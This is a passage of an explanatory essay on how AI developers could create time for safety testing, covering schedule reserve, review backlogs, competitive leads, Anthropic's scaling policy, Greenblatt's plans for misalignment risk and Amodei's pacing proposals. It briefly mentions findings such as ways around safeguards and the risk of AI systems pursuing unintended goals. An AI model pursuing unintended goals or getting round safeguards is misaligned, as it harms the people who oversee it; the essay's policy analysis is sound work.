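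Float arises from the order of the jobs, whereas schedule reserve is time that managers add because they expect surprises. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which builds scientific spacecraft, has a rule for how much to add. A project should have one month of reserve per year until engineers start assembling and testing the whole spacecraft, two months per year from then until it leaves for the launch site, and one week per month after it arrives there. A project with three years in the first stage, 18 months in the second and two months in the third would need about six and a half months of reserve. The rate rises towards launch, when tests of the complete spacecraft can reveal faults and little time remains to fix them.

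Schedule reserve still costs money, because the project has to pay its staff while they use it. NASA (2020) makes its chief financial officer's office responsible for its schedule management handbook. EFCOG's *Management of Schedule Reserve within the Integrated Master Schedule* describes work by a group of US Energy Department contractors on a consistent way to include reserve in a project's master schedule, monitor it and report it. Reporting shows managers when a project is using up its reserve, even if the launch date hasn't moved.

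An AI developer could do the same. Goddard's middle rate is a sixth of the schedule, or about eight days for a developer that releases a model every seven weeks. Eight more days would have more than doubled the single week GPT-4o's testers had, though they would still have had far less time than GPT-4's testers.

### Spare capacity to review findings

Tests produce findings that somebody has to investigate, such as a suspicious answer or a possible way around a safeguard. Suppose a team can clear μ findings a week and λ new ones arrive. If they arrive at random, take varying amounts of work and go through the team one at a time, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from arrival to resolution, in weeks:

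average time = 1/(μ − λ)

A team that can clear 10 findings a week finishes each one in half a week, on average, when 8 arrive per week, and in two weeks when 9.5 arrive. The workload has grown by less than a fifth, but each finding takes four times as long because it spends most of the time waiting behind others. A manager who looks only at how busy people are may see this as an improvement, since the team now works 95% of the time instead of 80%.

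The wait matters most just before a release. In the same model, the chance that a finding takes longer than t weeks to resolve is e^(−(μ − λ)t). A finding that arrives a week before the release has a 14% chance of still being unresolved on release day if eight findings arrive each week, and a 61% chance if 9.5 do.

A developer can buy this form of slack. If it hires enough reviewers to clear 12 findings a week, the average time to clear a finding falls from two weeks to two working days, with 9.5 still arriving each week. Because of Brooks's law, it has to hire them before the backlog builds up. Faster testing can use up the slack. If automated tests produce 12 findings a week and people can still clear only 10, the backlog grows by two every week.

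A developer can also free capacity by requiring fewer routine checks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes one such change. From October 2024, a model needed a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three, or sooner if its training had grown enough. Anthropic had found that the three-month interval forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations.

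### Spending a lead on testing

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model that needs eight weeks of testing, and a rival will release an equally good one in five weeks. The developer can either complete the tests and lose its place to the rival for three weeks, or keep its place by releasing after five weeks with three weeks of tests undone. By Saurin's definition, its slack is minus three weeks. Even the first five weeks of testing cost the developer the revenue it would have earned from the new model.

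Anthropic may have used part of a lead this way in 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog. Outsiders can't check how long the lead was or how much of it the delay used up.

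### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's willingness to promise a delay depends partly on its lead over other developers. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

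Its promises to delay concern "highly capable" models. For now, this means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The policy covers three situations:

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
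- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It will delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.
- A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to delaying when careless rivals are close behind, which is when competition leaves the least time. It also does not define a "significant lead" in weeks. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did when it moved the start of its next training run from November 2026 to January 2027.

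Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold for dangerous capabilities, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

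Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have read the earlier versions as a binding promise to pause alone. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Critics can reasonably answer that the old promise was most valuable in the situation the new one doesn't cover. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

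### Greenblatt's plans

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how much time different levels of political support would leave for reducing the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out these possibilities:

| Plan | Who makes the time available | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
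| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | Almost nobody, though a small team inside the company has some compute | Little or none |

Only Plan C depends on a company's willingness to use up its lead. The company would aim to hand the remaining work to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky" (improvised and unreliable). Plan A would provide at least 13 times as long as Plan C. Two years of serial research would fit easily into Plan A and perhaps into Plan B, but not into Plan C, however rich the company was. Under Plan D, the safety team would have to rely on spare capacity because it could not expect a later release date.

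### Why a lead is a poor reserve

A company with $130 billion in the bank can usually expect to have most of it next month. A lead over rivals is much less secure because its size depends on what they do. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes, in its own version of Plan C, that a competitor will overtake the leader within one to 12 months. Even if the leader uses its limited resources well, the plan does not ensure a high degree of safety.

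A lead is harder to use for safety work when its length is uncertain. Suppose managers think a rival is equally likely to catch up in two weeks or in eight. The average is five weeks, but if they spend four weeks on testing, they have a 50% chance of falling behind for two weeks. A cautious manager might therefore treat the lead as only two weeks. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness, since its promise requires "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, and rivals have good reasons to keep their progress secret.

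A lead can also shrink when the leader makes no mistakes. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. A rival that doubled its speed in the same way would match the leader's current model in two and a half weeks instead of five. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could erase the lead at once. Security work therefore uses up part of a lead but also helps protect the rest.

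A company can use its lead without anyone else's agreement, whereas one that waits for a treaty or a law may have no slack in the meantime.

### Common rules and minimum testing periods

A rule that applies to all competitors can create time slack without changing who is ahead. Suppose a law makes both developers in the earlier example test for eight weeks. The leader releases its model in week 8 and the rival in week 13, so the lead is still five weeks. Customers wait longer for both models, but neither developer loses its place by being careful. In the two-developer game, the rule would move both players from short to long testing, which gives each a higher payoff.

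The rule has to cover every developer close enough to the leader to benefit from ignoring it. If the tests delay the leader by eight weeks, a third developer six weeks behind could skip them and release its model two weeks before the leader. A developer four months behind could not overtake the leader by skipping them. Free models were recently about four months behind the best commercial ones, which suggests that a rule for commercial developers could require up to about four months of testing before it also had to cover developers of free models.

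Delays from a rule may also add up. If developers have to finish testing one model before they start training the next, the delay grows with each model, and a developer outside the rule has more opportunity to catch up. If developers can instead train the next model while testing the current one, an eight-week rule delays the whole series by about eight weeks.

A minimum period for outside evaluation would be a narrower rule. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show compliance with EU law, they should give evaluators adequate time. The code doesn't set one minimum for every evaluation because the time needed depends on the risk and the method.

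Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to publish comments on its risk reports within 30 days of receiving them, but requires such a review only for some reports on highly capable models. By the time they do, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy may already have approved the report and any related release. The company says it will try to complete these reviews before its board considers the report. But no rule makes releases wait for the reviews, so reviewers aren't guaranteed 30 days in which they could prevent a release.

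A minimum evaluation period would create time slack only if it started when evaluators received the final model and adequate access to it. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the rule by giving evaluators an early checkpoint and then changing the model. METR's access to OpenAI's models in 2025 ranged from one week to four, so even a four-week minimum would have given it more time in some cases.

### Amodei's proposal to pace development

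On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed wider rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage once they were more capable.

His plan had three steps, which developers and governments could take in a different order:

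1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training and safety practices as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would need to help, because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

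Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, and supported restricting its access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposed slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. This is a serious practical objection because the plan needs both governments' cooperation to work fully, but it isn't an argument against slowing down if they did cooperate.

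Critics doubted that companies would sacrifice sales, and told Mills that the financial incentives to keep advancing would always be stronger than those to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe AI can be scaled up safely. He wants the leading companies to stop using their computing power to improve their models, which would force a slowdown.

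### A waiting period for new models

Amodei made more specific proposals for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Under his proposals, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay. Developers would also have to assess risks before training new frontier models or using them internally, as well as before public release.

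These proposals would make the power to stop a release depend less on company managers. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer who oversees its policy normally make the final decision, though the board and the trust must approve it if the company relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead. The chief executive and that officer have more reason to worry about sales than the radiation staff had at Diablo Canyon, where they could halt work.

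It is less clear how much power Anthropic wants officials to have. According to Tech Trenches, the company had promoted a much narrower draft bill in October. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A law with such a high threshold would provide little time to investigate a finding whose importance was still uncertain.

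Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, questioned how much time the waiting period would gain. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate, they estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The gain is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. 126 days is about a third of the shortest extra time Amodei had hoped for.

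The result depends on one forecasting model, and other parts of Amodei's plan might add more delay. Besides postponing superintelligence, a waiting period is useful because it gives people 60 days to study a new model before it helps build another, more than twice as long as METR had with GPT-5.

### What has been adopted

By early December 2026, developers had made some progress on outside evaluation but little on coordinating their pace. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI had also promised to host embedded evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps across the industry. The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

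Evaluators have received less access than originally promised. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that they do not have full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that developers could satisfy requirements for tests and audits without changing anything important. Both problems would make it harder for evaluators to check whether developers were using extra time for safety.

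Anthropic introduced a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it judges internal use safe. Anthropic may lengthen the period later. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capability research and has not said that anyone will check compliance or publish records of how staff used the model. Embedded evaluators could check compliance if Anthropic gave them the necessary records.

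No federal law requires other developers to wait. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's legislative proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Tech Trenches adds that a company that had just raised $81 billion could more easily afford to test and wait than a smaller one trying to catch up. A law could reduce this disadvantage by applying only to developers near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, but a company that wanted to join them would still face the cost of testing and waiting.

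### Whether developers would use the time for checking

Extra time doesn't improve safety if a developer uses it to add features or starts its checks later. Amodei had a similar objection when people proposed pausing AI development in 2023. He thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so the same delay would be more useful.

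Anthropic's six-week postponement is some evidence that developers can use time well. Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway. But the company named the work it wanted to do and said it would extend the delay if it hadn't made enough progress by January.

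Whether a delay helps also depends on the reviewers' spare capacity. Suppose a team has 20 unresolved findings and can clear 10 a week, and managers postpone the release by four weeks. If 9.5 new findings arrive each week, the backlog falls by only 2 over the four weeks. If 8 arrive each week, it falls by 8. If developers stop changing the model and no new findings arrive, the team can clear all 20 in two weeks and use the other two to test the corrections.

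Developers could make such an outcome more likely by reserving the added days for specified checks, limiting changes to the model and letting evaluators confirm what staff did. Someone would also need the authority to extend the delay if the last test revealed a serious fault. Otherwise, the team could still have to release a model it knew was unsafe, even if it had used every extra day well.
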